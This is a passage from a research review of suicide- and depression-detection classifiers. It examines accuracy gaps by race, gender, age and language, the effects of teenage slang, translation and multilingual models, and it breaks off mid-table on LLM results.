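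The researchers also tried two ways of making the model fairer. One trained it to reduce its errors on whichever group it was doing worst on. The other added a penalty for differences between groups. They report recall and balanced accuracy, from which the share of people without depression whom the model flagged can be calculated as

share flagged = 1 + recall − 2 × balanced accuracy

Each cell below gives recall, then the share of people without depression flagged.

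| Group (depressed participants) | Original model | Worst-group training | Penalty for differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American (9) | 0.46, 4% | 0.74, 29% | 0.98, 85% |
| Hispanic (3) | 0.00, 0% | 0.88, 31% | 1.00, 84% |
| White (21) | 0.71, 20% | 0.63, 33% | 0.98, 84% |

The original model identified a larger share of depressed white participants than of depressed African Americans, but it also raised five times as many false alarms about white participants. Its balanced accuracy was 0.75 for white participants and 0.71 for African Americans, a much smaller gap than the one in recall. As with the best model in the seven-country study, much of the difference in recall came from flagging one group more readily.

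The penalty nearly equalised recall by making the model flag almost everyone. Junias and colleagues' fairness measure compares only recall, so this nearly useless model scored at least 0.98 out of 1. Worst-group training was a better compromise, but it still lowered balanced accuracy for white participants from 0.75 to 0.65.

The zero for Hispanic participants is based on three depressed people. A model that detects half of depressed Hispanic people would miss all three one time in eight. The direction of the racial gap also depended on the model. GPT-4o-mini, given one labelled interview as an example, had a balanced accuracy of 0.84 for African American participants and 0.66 for white participants.

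Gender differences were smaller. The original Mental-RoBERTa model found 53 per cent of depressed women and 39 per cent of depressed men, with balanced accuracies of 0.73 and 0.67.

### Who tells anyone about suicidal thoughts

Evidence on suicide itself comes mainly from surveys. Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*, surveyed 1,074 people in five states who had ever had suicidal thoughts. About three quarters had told someone. After adjustment for age, income, attitudes to mental health care and other factors, the odds of having told anyone were 0.28 times as high for Black participants as for white participants, and 0.66 times as high for Hispanic participants. If 80 per cent of white people with suicidal thoughts tell someone, these ratios imply that about 53 per cent of Black people and 73 per cent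 of Hispanic people do.

A text classifier can't detect thoughts that a person never writes down. For any group,

recall among everyone at risk = share who write about it × recall among those who do

Suppose a classifier catches 80 per cent of the at-risk people in each racial group who write about their suicidal thoughts. If people wrote about these thoughts at the same rates as they told someone, the classifier would catch 64 per cent of all at-risk white people and 42 per cent of all at-risk Black people. A test on posts alone would show no gap. The survey asked about telling relatives, friends, professionals and helplines, not about posting online, so the real gap on social media could be larger or smaller.

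Groups that express suicidal thoughts less often are not necessarily at lower risk. Rodriguez and colleagues cite research in which Black and Hispanic Americans were less likely than white Americans to report suicidal thoughts in the past year but more likely to report an attempt. Bommersbach, Rosenheck and Rhee (2023), in *Racial and ethnic differences in suicidal behavior and mental health service use*, note that suicide rates had been rising among Black and Hispanic Americans while falling among white Americans.

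The evidence on gender is weaker. Women in the survey had somewhat higher odds of having told someone, but the difference was not statistically significant. A meta-analysis summarised by Rodriguez and colleagues found more disclosure among women, and more in online writing than in speech. In China, *Characteristics of High Suicide Risk Messages From Users of a Social Network* reports that women were more likely to express suicidal thoughts in comments on Sina Weibo. If men write about suicide less often, training data will under-represent them, even though more men than women die by suicide.

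### The missing audits of suicide-risk classifiers

No one seems to have published an audit comparing the accuracy of a social media suicide-risk classifier by the writers' race or sex. Most datasets don't record either. *Understanding Mental Health Content on Social Media* (2025), a review of the field, notes that most models for suicidal ideation have not been validated across demographic groups.

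In *Detecting suicide risk among U.S. servicemembers and veterans*, Zuromski, Low and colleagues (2024) built a classifier from posts on RallyPoint, a social network for the American military. Men made up 86 per cent of the users in their sample. They had to add military expressions to their labelling rules, such as "eating a round" and fears of becoming "one of the 22 a day", a reference to a widely quoted figure for veteran suicides. A classifier trained on civilian posts could easily miss these expressions.

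The best model had a recall of 0.85 and a precision of 0.64. It missed 16 suicidal posts in the test set, which implies that the set contained about 107. If women wrote these posts in proportion to their share of users, only about 15 came from women, too few for a useful comparison by gender.

Researchers have compared groups more often in models that predict suicide or suicide attempts from health records, with mixed results. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports zero recall for Black patients in some tests, but one outcome had only one Black patient with an attempt and another had twelve. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction*, accuracy varied by race and sex, but most of the confidence intervals overlapped. In *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric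 hospitalization using transformer based models*, a model for veterans leaving psychiatric hospitals had an AUC of 0.62 for men and 0.56 for women, in a group that was 92 per cent male.

Suicide-risk models can perform similarly across racial groups. *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* reports a model based on adolescents' questionnaire answers with an AUC of 0.79 for Black patients and 0.82 for white patients, a difference that could be due to chance. The training and test data together included 200 Black adolescents with suicide attempts, and everyone answered the same questions. A social media classifier has neither advantage, since it depends on what each person chooses to write.

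Training on text specific to a group has helped in at least one suicide study. According to *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation*, researchers analysing official narratives of violent deaths in 37 states identified suicides among Black people significantly better when they used race-specific narratives. Other people wrote these narratives after the deaths, so they don't depend on what a person at risk is willing to post.

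## Teenagers and older adults

Age can affect a classifier in the same two ways as race. People of different ages write differently, and some age groups barely appear in the training data. Teenagers write much of that data, but their posts are hard to interpret because they joke about suicide and keep inventing words for it. Older adults write very little of it, although they have the highest suicide rates in many countries. For instance, Dzafic and colleagues cite a demographic study that found that people over 75 had the highest rates in Türkiye.

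Suicide is also the third leading cause of death worldwide among people aged 15 to 29, according to World Health Organization figures that Blum, Liscio and colleagues (2025) quote in *Reading Between the Signs*. Because young people rarely die of other causes, suicide can account for a large share of their deaths even if their suicide rate is lower than that of people over 75.

### Slang, jokes and coded words

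*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) uses text that teenagers typed on their phones, including messages and web searches. The two main groups had 208 and 257 people aged 13 to 18 at elevated risk of suicide. Their entries included "kms" for "kill myself" and "sewerslide" for "suicide". An abbreviation like "kms" can be a joke or a warning. "Missed the bus kms" is probably a complaint, but "thinking about kms" may be serious.

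Bloom and colleagues built a list of suicide-related terms for teenagers by adapting older lists from crisis-text and online therapy services. They tested it on 171,468 entries from 22 participants, of which trained readers had labelled 749 as suicide-related. The new list had a recall of 0.86, a precision of 0.57 and an F1 of 0.68. Two of the older lists, which were not designed for young people, did worse. This comes close to a test of general-purpose tools on teenagers, but the new list was adapted to the medium as well as the age group, because the researchers had refined it on teenagers' phone entries.

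In a third group, aged 8 to 16, the new list's F1 was only 0.40. The rarity of suicide-related entries more than explains the drop, since only 34 of the group's 54,221 entries were about suicide. If the list had kept the recall and false-alarm rate it had among the older teenagers, its F1 would have been about 0.27. The low F1 therefore doesn't show that younger children's language is harder to classify.

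Readers then examined all 8,247 entries the list had flagged in one of the older groups and found that 4,399 were about suicide. An estimated 20.2 per cent of these were jokes or exaggeration, and only 14.5 per cent expressed the writer's own genuine, current and active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The rest included worries about friends, past episodes and references to films.

Teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were about as likely to joke about suicide as those without one (odds ratio 0.98, margin of error 0.59 to 1.64), but their odds of writing a genuine, current first-person statement about suicide were about three times as high. A classifier that treats jokes as warnings will therefore raise many false alarms, and one that treats them as a sign of safety will miss people at risk.

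Emoji are similarly ambiguous, since a skull often means the writer is laughing. Some developers discard them. *CautionSuicide* (2024), a paper on a suicide-risk detector for chatbot conversations, deleted special characters before training, which probably removed the emoji too.

### Slang that goes out of date

The posts in SDD end in January 2021, so a model trained on them has no examples of slang that appeared later. It may break an unfamiliar word such as "sewerslide" into "sewer" and "slide", neither of which relates to death. Bloom and colleagues point out that teenagers who know someone is monitoring them change their wording to avoid detection. Developers would have to keep updating any word list or model they deploy.

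It is unclear how quickly accuracy declines as slang changes. *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums* (2017) compares several methods on posts from ReachOut, a support forum for young people. All of them did substantially worse on the 2017 test posts than on the 2016 ones. However, the errors seem to have come from confusing levels of concern, and nobody traced them to new slang. A better test would be to train a model on posts from one year and try it on teenagers' and adults' posts from each later year. If slang is the cause, accuracy should fall faster for teenagers.

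### What conversational context adds

A friend's reply can show whether a message is a joke. In *Triaging Casual From Critical*, Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026) studied private Instagram messages donated by 151 people aged 13 to 21 in the United States. Researchers had sorted the 2,019 conversation segments about self-harm or suicide into three categories: "self" for the writer's own thoughts or acts, "other" for someone else's, and "hyperbole" for jokes and exaggerations such as "This homework is killing me!"

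Their best model, a compact version of BERT called DistilBERT, was 99 per cent accurate at separating messages about self-harm or suicide from other messages. This measures how well it recognises the subject rather than the risk. When the researchers removed related keywords, accuracy fell to 88 per cent. On the three finer categories, the model was 89 per cent accurate with single messages and 91 per cent with whole segments, typically 15 to 20 messages long.

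| Category | Recall, single message | Recall, segment | F1, single message | F1, segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Other | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Hyperbole | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Context helped most with messages about other people. It also helped with some personal disclosures. For example, the model labelled one message about wanting to die as hyperbole until it also had the reply, in which a friend begged the writer not to do it. Even with context, the model missed 21 per cent of the disclosures in the "self" category. In 39 of the 83 errors the researchers list, the model labelled a genuine disclosure as hyperbole, and in 15 it made the opposite mistake.

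The paper gives conflicting sizes for the categories. Its text has 1,262 "self" segments and 498 "hyperbole" segments, but a table has these numbers the other way round. The table is probably right, because the recalls for single messages then give the reported accuracy:

0.247 × 0.73 + 0.128 × 0.78 + 0.625 × 0.97 = 0.89

The numbers in the text would give a result of 0.80. If the table is right, about 62 per cent of the segments were hyperbole, so a program that labelled every segment hyperbole would be right about that often.

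The scores may also be too high. Qadir and colleagues enlarged the dataset with altered copies of conversations, made, for example, by replacing words with synonyms. They tested on a fifth of the data, which would be 404 of the original segments. But 83 errors at an error rate of 9 to 11 per cent would require at least 750 test examples, so the test set probably included altered copies, and the model may have trained on other versions of the same conversations.

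More context can't reveal everything about how a person feels. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) gave language models the Instagram messages of 80 adolescents, about 2.41 million in all, and had the models predict the adolescents' answers to questionnaires. The models predicted visible experiences, such as discrimination, better than whether someone felt supported. They often took a kind message as evidence that the recipient felt supported, even when the recipient had reported otherwise. None of the questionnaires measured suicide risk.

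### When the safe examples are all teenagers

Because SDD's non-suicidal posts come from r/teenagers, a model trained on it may learn to classify posts that sound like a teenager's as non-suicidal. This is an inference from the dataset's design, and no published study seems to have tested it.

One reason to think these classifiers may fail on other age groups is that a program can often tell a writer's age from text. In *TextAge* (2024), models that sorted writing by age group did well on children and less well on people in their fifties, sixties and seventies, for whom there were few samples.

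Suppose a model gives a post odds of 9 to 1 of being suicidal, a probability of 0.9. The writer then adds some slang and a mention of school, which together are 20 times as common in r/teenagers as in r/SuicideWatch. With these invented figures,

new odds = 9 × 1/20 = 0.45, a probability of 0.31

At a threshold of 0.5, the model would no longer flag the post, although nothing about the writer's risk has changed.

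The real effect could be much smaller. Teenagers also post in r/SuicideWatch, so some of SDD's suicidal examples must be in teenagers' language. A plain statement of suicidal intent would also probably outweigh a mention of school. The danger is greatest for short posts that only hint at suicidal thoughts.

The safe half of SDD probably also contains talk of suicide. *Robin* (2022), which describes a collection of suicide-related texts, lists r/teenagers among its sources of flippant references to suicide. Labelling these posts non-suicidal may help a model ignore harmless jokes, but it could also teach the model to treat a joking tone as a sign of safety. Bloom and colleagues' results don't support treating it that way.

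Classifiers trained with comparison posts that lack such jokes may make the opposite error and flag harmless posts. *Data requirements for suicidal and depressive thought detection from Reddit* (Chakka, 2025), a paper by a high-school student, used everyday posts from forums about subjects such as gaming, humour and news for comparison. The best of three models correctly classified only 12 of 30 harmless sentences that Chakka had written, many containing words such as "killing" or "dying". Chakka meant the sentences to imitate teenage slang, but most use ordinary idioms, and one is about claiming social security at 62. They also can't show whether a model would miss a suicidal teenager, because they are all harmless.

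Developers still use r/teenagers as the safe class. The detector in *CautionSuicide* was 94.3 per cent accurate on held-out posts from such a dataset, and *A Machine Learning Approach for Detection of Mental Health Conditions and Cyberbullying* (2025) uses a version with 232,074 posts. Testing on posts from the same dataset can't reveal the problem.

A fair test would train two models on the same r/SuicideWatch posts. Model A would get its non-suicidal posts from r/teenagers, and model B from forums not aimed at one age group, such as r/confidence and r/geopolitics, which *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* uses. All the posts would have to be of similar length. Researchers would then test both models on posts by people whose age they knew and whose risk clinicians had assessed, with thresholds that gave both models the same false-alarm rate in each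 age group. The quantity to measure is

(B's recall − A's recall among teenagers) − (B's recall − A's recall among adults)

A result clearly above zero would confirm the hazard. An easier first check would be to make two versions of the same suicidal posts, one with "I have school tomorrow" added and one with "I have work tomorrow", and compare a model's scores.

### Training on teenagers' own posts

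Developers can also train a model on teenagers' posts from the start. Blum and colleagues used the forum of De Kindertelefoon, a Dutch support service, where people aged 12 to 18 discuss their problems. They aimed to predict which users would later write about their own suicidal thoughts or behaviour, using only their earlier posts.

The researchers first trained a detector on 2,007 labelled posts and ran it on the whole forum of more than 37,000 posts. It identified 284 users who had written a suicidal post after some earlier activity and 7,256 who had never written one. A second model used up to 30 of each user's earlier posts and replies to predict who would write a suicidal post. Its balanced accuracy was 0.73 and its recall 0.71, which implies that it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the users who never wrote one. Because so few users went on to write a suicidal post, precision was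 only 0.10.

Half the users had written three or fewer posts and replies, so the model often had little text on which to base a prediction. Some predictions also gave little warning. For 23 per cent of the users in Blum and colleagues' analysis of timing, the post that most influenced the prediction came less than a day before the suicidal one.

Blum and colleagues say researchers still need to test the method in other languages and on other platforms, especially ones that aren't about adolescent mental health. They also warn that the Dutch language model they started from may have learned little teenage slang. Because the labels depend on what users disclosed, someone who was suicidal but never wrote about it is labeled not at risk. The researchers didn't compare their model with one trained on adults' writing, so the study can't show how much training on teenagers' writing helped.

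### Older adults

The clearest test of a model across age groups is for depression, and it uses speech rather than social media posts. In *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models*, Rutowski, Shriberg and colleagues (2024) trained a model on transcripts of Americans aged 18 to 65 (average age 30) talking about their lives. The labels came from the PHQ-8 questionnaire. The model's AUC was 0.828 on new speakers from the same population and 0.761 on people from a retirement community.

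The drop was larger than average among the retirement community's oldest members. AUC was 0.782 for those aged 46 to 65 but 0.688 for those over 65, so for the older group the model lost about 43 per cent of its original advantage over guessing. Rutowski and colleagues, who worked for the company that developed the model, nevertheless describe its portability as excellent. They point out that AUC was 0.82 for seniors whose questionnaire results stayed on the same side of the cutoff. But leaving out the other seniors probably removed the hardest cases, and the researchers did not do the same for the younger speakers.

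The model may have done worse on people over 65 because they express depression differently, or because the speech-recognition software made more mistakes with their voices. Without a model trained on older people, it is impossible to tell whether more data from them would help.

No one seems to have published the accuracy of a suicide-risk text classifier specifically for people over 65. The participants in *Detection of Suicidal Ideation in Clinical Interviews for Depression* were older than most Reddit users, with an average age of 53, but that study analysed interview transcripts and wasn't about older adults. If the ages of its 305 participants followed a bell curve, about 47 were over 65. Clinicians judged only 69 of the 305 to be at any risk of suicide, so perhaps ten of those were over 65.

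An older person might write "I've had a good life and I'm ready to join my wife." This could express suicidal thoughts or a calm acceptance of death, and a model trained mainly on younger people's posts has few examples to learn the difference from. Collecting more Reddit posts would mostly add more posts by young people.

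## Translation and multilingual models trained for the task

More English posts from Reddit would help people who write in other languages even less than they would help older adults. Developers usually have few labelled posts in those languages, so they try to reuse English ones. They can translate a list of warning phrases, translate each new post into English, translate the training data, or train a multilingual model on one language and apply it to others. They can also label posts in the new language, which usually costs the most.

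### Translating a list of warning phrases

The simplest approach is to run an English list of suicidal phrases through a translation program and flag posts that contain the results. In *Lexicography Saves Lives (LSL)*, Schoene, Ortega and colleagues (2024) did the first step, translating 50 English phrases, such as "tired of living" and "better off without me", into 200 languages. At least two native speakers then rated the translated list in each of five languages. The raters were members of the public with no clinical training.

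| Language | Meaning kept (1 to 4) | Share of phrases people use about suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Galician | 3.48 | 0.96 |
| Danish | 3.74 | 0.86 |
| Catalan | 3.68 | 0.80 |
| German | 3.12 | 0.74 |
| Finnish | 2.80 | 0.48 |

The Catalan translation of "slit my wrist" means "I have cut your hand", which turns self-harm into an attack on someone else. The German translation means "cut my wrist off". A rater suggested "ritzen" instead, a verb that literally means "to scratch" and that Germans use for cutting oneself.

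Other translations are correct but unnatural. The program translated "my suicide letter" as "mein Selbstmordbrief", which Germans rarely if ever say. They normally write "Abschiedsbrief", or farewell letter. The same words can also mislead when translated from German into English, because a literal translation of a post could mention only scratching, or a farewell letter that might be to colleagues.

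A translated list also lacks expressions that have no direct English counterpart. The Danish "stille træskoene" (to put down one's clogs) and the Turkish "nalları dikmek" (to put up the horseshoes) both mean to die. Like "kick the bucket", they refer to death in general rather than suicide. But a Danish post about wanting to put down one's clogs would not match any phrase on the list, and a literal translation would give an English classifier a sentence with no reference to death.

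### Translating each post

A developer can instead translate every new post into English and run an existing classifier on the translation. This needs no labelled posts in the new language, but the classifier can't recover anything lost in translation. It also has to score translated English, which was rare in its training data.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Lingual Suicidal-Oriented Word Embedding toward Suicide Prevention*, translated Korean posts into English and Chinese to use suicide dictionaries in those languages. The Chinese dictionary had 2,168 words scored by experts. For English, they used posts from the C-SSRS set, and for Korean, they automatically extracted 1,000 keywords from suicide forums. They adjusted each language's word embeddings with its dictionary, so that the numbers representing a word also reflected its link to suicide, and then trained a neural network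 to classify the posts. The table gives percentage accuracy for one of the two types of embedding they tried.

| Text | Ordinary embeddings | Adjusted with a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Korean original | 85.7 | 86.4 |
| English translation | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| Chinese translation | 81.6 | 79.6 |
| All three combined | – | 87.5 |

The most accurate model, at 87.5 per cent, still used the Korean text. Translation alone lowered accuracy by three to four points, and the foreign dictionaries didn't make up any of the loss. Combining all three languages added only 1.1 points to the best Korean model in the table. Combining several models often improves accuracy slightly whatever they are trained on, and Lee and colleagues didn't test a combination of three Korean models for comparison.

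Their labels also have the same weakness as SDD's. The suicidal posts came from "Talking about Suicide", a forum on the Korean site Naver Cafe, and the others from two forums for everyday conversation. The published precision and recall imply that half of the test posts were suicidal. The Korean keywords came partly from other posts in "Talking about Suicide", so they may have helped the model recognise the forum.

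The loss from translation might be larger in practice, because Lee and colleagues trained their English model on translated Korean posts, so it could adjust to the translator's wording and to the problems Koreans write about. They found that 44 of the top 100 keywords in Korean suicide posts, including words about school grades, jobs and appearance, were not among the top 100 in English or Chinese. A classifier trained on r/SuicideWatch would have had little chance to learn that these words are associated with suicide risk.

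### Arabic helpline calls in English

The best evidence for translation comes from Lebanon's national suicide helpline. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of 383 calls in Levantine Arabic, labelled using the C-SSRS questions that operators complete for each caller. A call was high-risk if the caller reported a method, an intention to act or a specific plan. The researchers trained five language models separately on the Arabic transcripts and on English translations, then tested both versions on the same 60 calls. The table shows AUC for detecting high-risk calls. Size is in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

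| Model | Arabic | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| General, 1.5 billion | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Arabic-centred, 8 billion | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| General, 14 billion | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| General, 70 billion | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Arabic-centred, 70 billion | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Translation helped or made little difference for four of the five models. The smallest model gained the most, perhaps because a 72-billion-parameter translator had already interpreted the dialect for it. Ma and colleagues suggest that the models' greater exposure to English may have made up for what the translation lost.

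Only 18 of the 60 test calls were high-risk, so one call changes recall by more than five percentage points. The best English model found 16 of the 18 and raised 6 false alarms, while the best Arabic model found 12 and raised 3. These differences could be due to chance.

The study also excluded 29 of 438 transcripts (6.6 per cent) because the translator produced malformed or incomplete text for them. The researchers removed these calls from both languages to keep the comparison fair, but a working helpline could not drop those callers.

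Calls are probably also easier to translate than posts. Operators ask about suicidal thoughts directly, so many transcripts must contain a plain question and answer, while someone posting on social media may only hint. And because the models were trained on these calls, the results don't show how well a classifier trained on English Reddit posts would do on the calls.

### Translating the training data

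Developers can also translate the labelled posts and train a model in the new language. New posts then need no translation, but the model learns from translated posts about the problems of people in another country. Each post keeps its original label even if the translation changes its meaning, so a post mistranslated into Catalan as being about cutting someone else's hand would still be labelled suicidal.

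Zevallos, Schoene and Ortega (2025), in *The First Multilingual Model For The Detection of Suicide Texts*, started with 2,068 Spanish tweets, 498 of which human readers had labelled as suicidal. They translated the tweets into English, German, Catalan, Portuguese and Italian and trained three multilingual models on the results. The best model, mT5, had F1 scores of 88.1 in English, 87.7 in Spanish, 86.1 in German and Catalan, 84.8 in Portuguese and 83.2 in Italian.

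None of this shows how well mT5 works on posts that people wrote in English, German, Catalan, Portuguese or Italian, because all the tweets in those languages are machine translations. The paper's stated test set, the LSL phrase list, has only 50 entries per language and was itself machine-translated from English.

It is also unclear how that list could have produced the published scores. The list has no non-suicidal examples, which an AUC requires, and accuracy on 50 phrases could only change in steps of two percentage points. The scores may instead come from the 414 tweets set aside for tuning the models. In that case, unless every translation of a tweet was set aside along with the original, mT5 could have trained on the Spanish version of a tweet and then been tested on the Italian version.

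Zevallos and colleagues checked the translations with perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the words of a text. Low perplexity indicates fluent text but not a faithful translation, so the check can miss a fluent mistranslation such as "I have cut your hand."

In *Leveraging LLMs for Translating and Classifying Mental Health Data*, Skianis, Doğruöz and Pavlopoulos (2024) had GPT-3.5, without further training, classify 3,553 English Reddit posts into four levels of depression severity, then translate the posts into Greek and classify them again. Macro F1 was 0.17 in English and 0.16 in Greek.

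The small drop is not reassuring, because the English score was already so low. A program that labelled every post "minimum" would have had a macro F1 of 0.21. The results for individual levels changed much more. GPT-3.5 found 71 per cent of the severe posts in English but only 28 per cent in Greek, while its recall for moderate posts rose from 22 to 55 per cent. Translation can therefore move many of the most serious cases to a lower level with little change in the average score. The posts were all originally written in English, so the experiment also leaves out any difference in how Greeks describe depression.

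### Multilingual encoders and the shared embedding space

A multilingual encoder is a neural network trained on text in many languages. It converts a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that work like coordinates. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar coordinates whatever their language, so researchers say the languages share an embedding space. If "I want to die" and the Spanish "quiero morir" have similar coordinates, a classifier trained to flag the first should also flag the second.

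Researchers can train a multilingual encoder, such as multilingual BERT or XLM-RoBERTa, on labelled posts in one language and apply it to a second language without any labelled posts in that language. *Rumour Detection via Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (2021) describes this procedure for detecting rumours rather than suicide risk.

Let f(x) be the coordinates of an English sentence x. A simple classifier computes

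log-odds of risk = w · f(x) + b

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. If the same sentence in Spanish has the coordinates f(x) + d, its log-odds differ by w · d. Suppose this difference is −1.5 for every Spanish sentence. A sentence with a probability of 0.73 in English then gets 0.38 in Spanish, and the classifier misses it at a threshold of 0.5. But the Spanish sentences keep their order, so AUC doesn't change, and a lower threshold solves the problem. If d varies from sentence to sentence, the order changes as well, and no threshold can restore it.

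Idioms are one source of such variation, since an encoder whose training data rarely included the Danish idiom may place it near sentences about shoes. Slurs are also specific to a language and cause similar problems. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a hate-speech model trained for the task only in English performed notably poorly on slurs in other languages.

A classifier that learned from English to look for "I" loses one of its cues in languages that often omit the subject. Spanish speakers usually drop the pronoun for "I" because the verb ending already shows who is speaking. Korean, Japanese and Chinese speakers often leave out the subject even though the verb doesn't identify it, so readers and translation programs have to infer from context whether the writer or someone else wants to die.

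In Turkish, "ölmek istiyorum" ("I want to die") and "ölmek istemiyorum" ("I don't want to die") differ only by a short element inside the verb. In languages that build words this way, such elements carry much of the meaning, and an encoder may handle them badly. Arabic can also express several English words in one, and the median helpline call had 732 words in Arabic but 934 in English.

Multilingual encoders split text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary shared by all their languages. Common English words often have their own token, while words in languages with less training text break into many fragments. This makes the meaning harder to recover, and long posts reach the encoder's token limit sooner. With a limit of 512 tokens, an encoder could process about 390 words at 1.3 tokens per word, but only about 170 at 3 tokens per word (rates invented for illustration). If a writer mentions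 suicide only at the end of a long post, that part may be cut off.

It is hard to tell how much each of these problems matters. When Ma and colleagues trained multilingual BERT on the Arabic calls to detect milder suicidal thoughts, it labelled every test call positive. Yet it had the highest macro F1 of the four encoders they tried in Arabic at detecting high-risk calls, so poor handling of Arabic words can't fully explain the first result.

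In *Evaluating and explaining training strategies for zero-shot cross-lingual news sentiment analysis*, Andrenšek, Koloski and colleagues (2024) found that similarity between languages was not enough to predict successful transfer, and that similar content and structure could be equally important. If this also holds for suicide risk, a classifier trained on r/SuicideWatch might do better on a Korean suicide forum than on German tweets.

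### Posts labelled in their own language

Labelling posts in the new language avoids translation, but the results still depend on what the labels measure. Two studies of the Chinese microblogging site Sina Weibo got very different results.

For *SOS-1K*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 1,249 comments from a single Weibo blog. A large language model labelled them on a scale from 0 to 10, and experts reviewed the labels. The best classifier, a version of BERT trained on 3.36 million Chinese texts related to mental health, had an F1 of 88.4 per cent for separating high risk from low risk, but only 50.9 per cent on the full scale. Ordinary Chinese BERT did almost as well on the simpler task, at 87.6 per cent.

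"Low risk" in this dataset includes people who say they want to die but have not begun planning suicide. These people wrote roughly half of the low-risk comments, so the simpler task is mainly to detect plans. The training and test comments came from the same blog.

Qi and colleagues used machine translation to produce extra training examples, translating comments into five other languages and back to get reworded copies. Adding these copies raised the best model's score on the full scale to 55.5 per cent but lowered the scores of two of the other six models.

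Cheng, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Suicide Risk and Emotional Distress in Chinese Social Media*, took their labels from a questionnaire instead. They surveyed 974 Weibo users and used the Chinese version of LIWC to analyse their public posts from the previous year. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.48 for identifying people with high suicide risk, no better than guessing. Among the 117 who said they had told others on Weibo that they wanted to kill themselves, the AUC was 0.61.

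The gap between the two studies resembles the one between forum labels and clinical assessments in English. Cheng and colleagues used posts in their original language and still couldn't identify the people at risk, so language can't be the only obstacle. But their method only counted words by category, so a modern encoder might find more.

In Cheng and colleagues' Chinese data, two familiar English warning signs were not reliable: use of "I" had no significant link with suicide risk, and words about death were associated with severe stress but not with suicide risk. The researchers suggest that "I" has a more communal sense in Chinese, and that people at high risk may express suicidal thoughts indirectly in public. Chinese also often omits subject pronouns, which could weaken the link between "I" and risk.

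The markers found in the study need confirmation. The study covered 72 measures of language for each of five outcomes, or 360 combinations. Testing each combination separately at the usual 5 per cent level would produce about 18 false findings, and the study reports 16 findings. It used a stepwise method instead of separate tests, but some of the 16 are probably chance results.

### The missing direct test

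Testing whether an English suicide-risk classifier works in another language requires running it, unchanged, on posts originally written in that language. Published tests of this kind are rare, if any exist. Dzafic and colleagues did not run one on their Turkish corpus. They call translating English datasets into Turkish unfeasible, but they did not test that claim.

*Language-Agnostic Suicidal Risk Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) used large language models to extract signs of risk from transcripts of Chinese speech, rather than social media posts, and describe them in English or Chinese. On one of two tasks, classifiers trained on the English descriptions beat those trained on the Chinese ones. The best accuracies on the two tasks were 66 and 64 per cent. These classifiers were trained on data from the new task, so the result doesn't show how well an existing English classifier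 would work without such data.

Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, used native suicide datasets in Thai, Portuguese, Arabic and Spanish, and found that scores were generally lower on posts translated into English and back. With datasets like these, a researcher could run an English classifier on machine translations of the posts and again on translations by bilingual people who know the local idioms. Any improvement with the human translations would show how much the machine translation had lost. If a model trained on the original posts still did better, the remaining gap would reflect differences in the platform, the labels and the way people express distress, which better translation can't remove.

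## Whether large language models close the gap

Most of the classifiers described so far learned from one collection of labelled posts. A general large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, doesn't need such a collection. A developer can give it a post, ask "Does this post express suicidal thoughts?", and use the answer as the label. This could avoid the problems of narrow training data, but LLMs have other weaknesses, and much of the evidence on them outside English concerns depression rather than suicide.

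### What broad training could fix

LLMs learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of text from many countries, which probably includes British slang, Danish idioms and teenage jokes as well as Reddit posts. An LLM that has not been fine-tuned on forum labels should also be less likely to treat a long post as suicidal or a mention of school as safe.

Consider "I might top myself" again. With the invented figures used earlier, 2 in 100 Americans and 60 in 100 Britons who write the sentence are at risk. If a post gives no clue to the writer's country, the best estimate is an average weighted by how many of the people who write the sentence come from each country:

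probability of risk = American share × 0.02 + British share × 0.60

With equal shares of British and American writers, the estimate is 0.31. A model that learned mostly from American text might behave as if 90 per cent of these writers were American, which lowers the estimate to about 0.08. Telling the model that the writer is British should raise its estimate to 0.60 without any new training.

The correction works only if the LLM has learned the local meaning and responds to information about the writer. Most LLMs learn from far more English than any other language. Developers then usually adjust them using people's ratings of their answers, and the raters' sense of what sounds serious may reflect their own culture. Research cited in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West* found that the values in LLMs' answers tend to be closest to those of the United States and other English-speaking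 countries.

*Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (Xu and Hu, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a model's answers may differ between languages. The model may have had too little training text in a language, so it makes more mistakes of every kind. Or the language may act as a cue to a culture and shift the answers in one direction. More training text should reduce the mistakes, but it could leave the shift unchanged or even strengthen it.

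### Suicidal ideation in four languages

Raihan and colleagues tested seven LLMs on eight datasets in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. Four are about depression. The other four consist of tweets labelled for suicidal ideation, ranging in size from 1,068 tweets in Spanish to 14,576 in Arabic. Experts labelled the Portuguese tweets but not the Thai ones, and the researchers don't report whether experts labelled the Arabic and Spanish ones.

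The researchers tried three kinds of prompt. One contained only instructions, another added five labelled examples, and the third asked the model to pay attention to emotions and reason step by step. The table shows F1 for suicidal ideation with the step-by-step prompt. The last column shows how much each model's F1 fell when the researchers machine-translated the tweets into English and back.

| Model | Portuguese | Thai | Arabic | Spanish | Loss after translation |
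|---|---|---|---|---|---|
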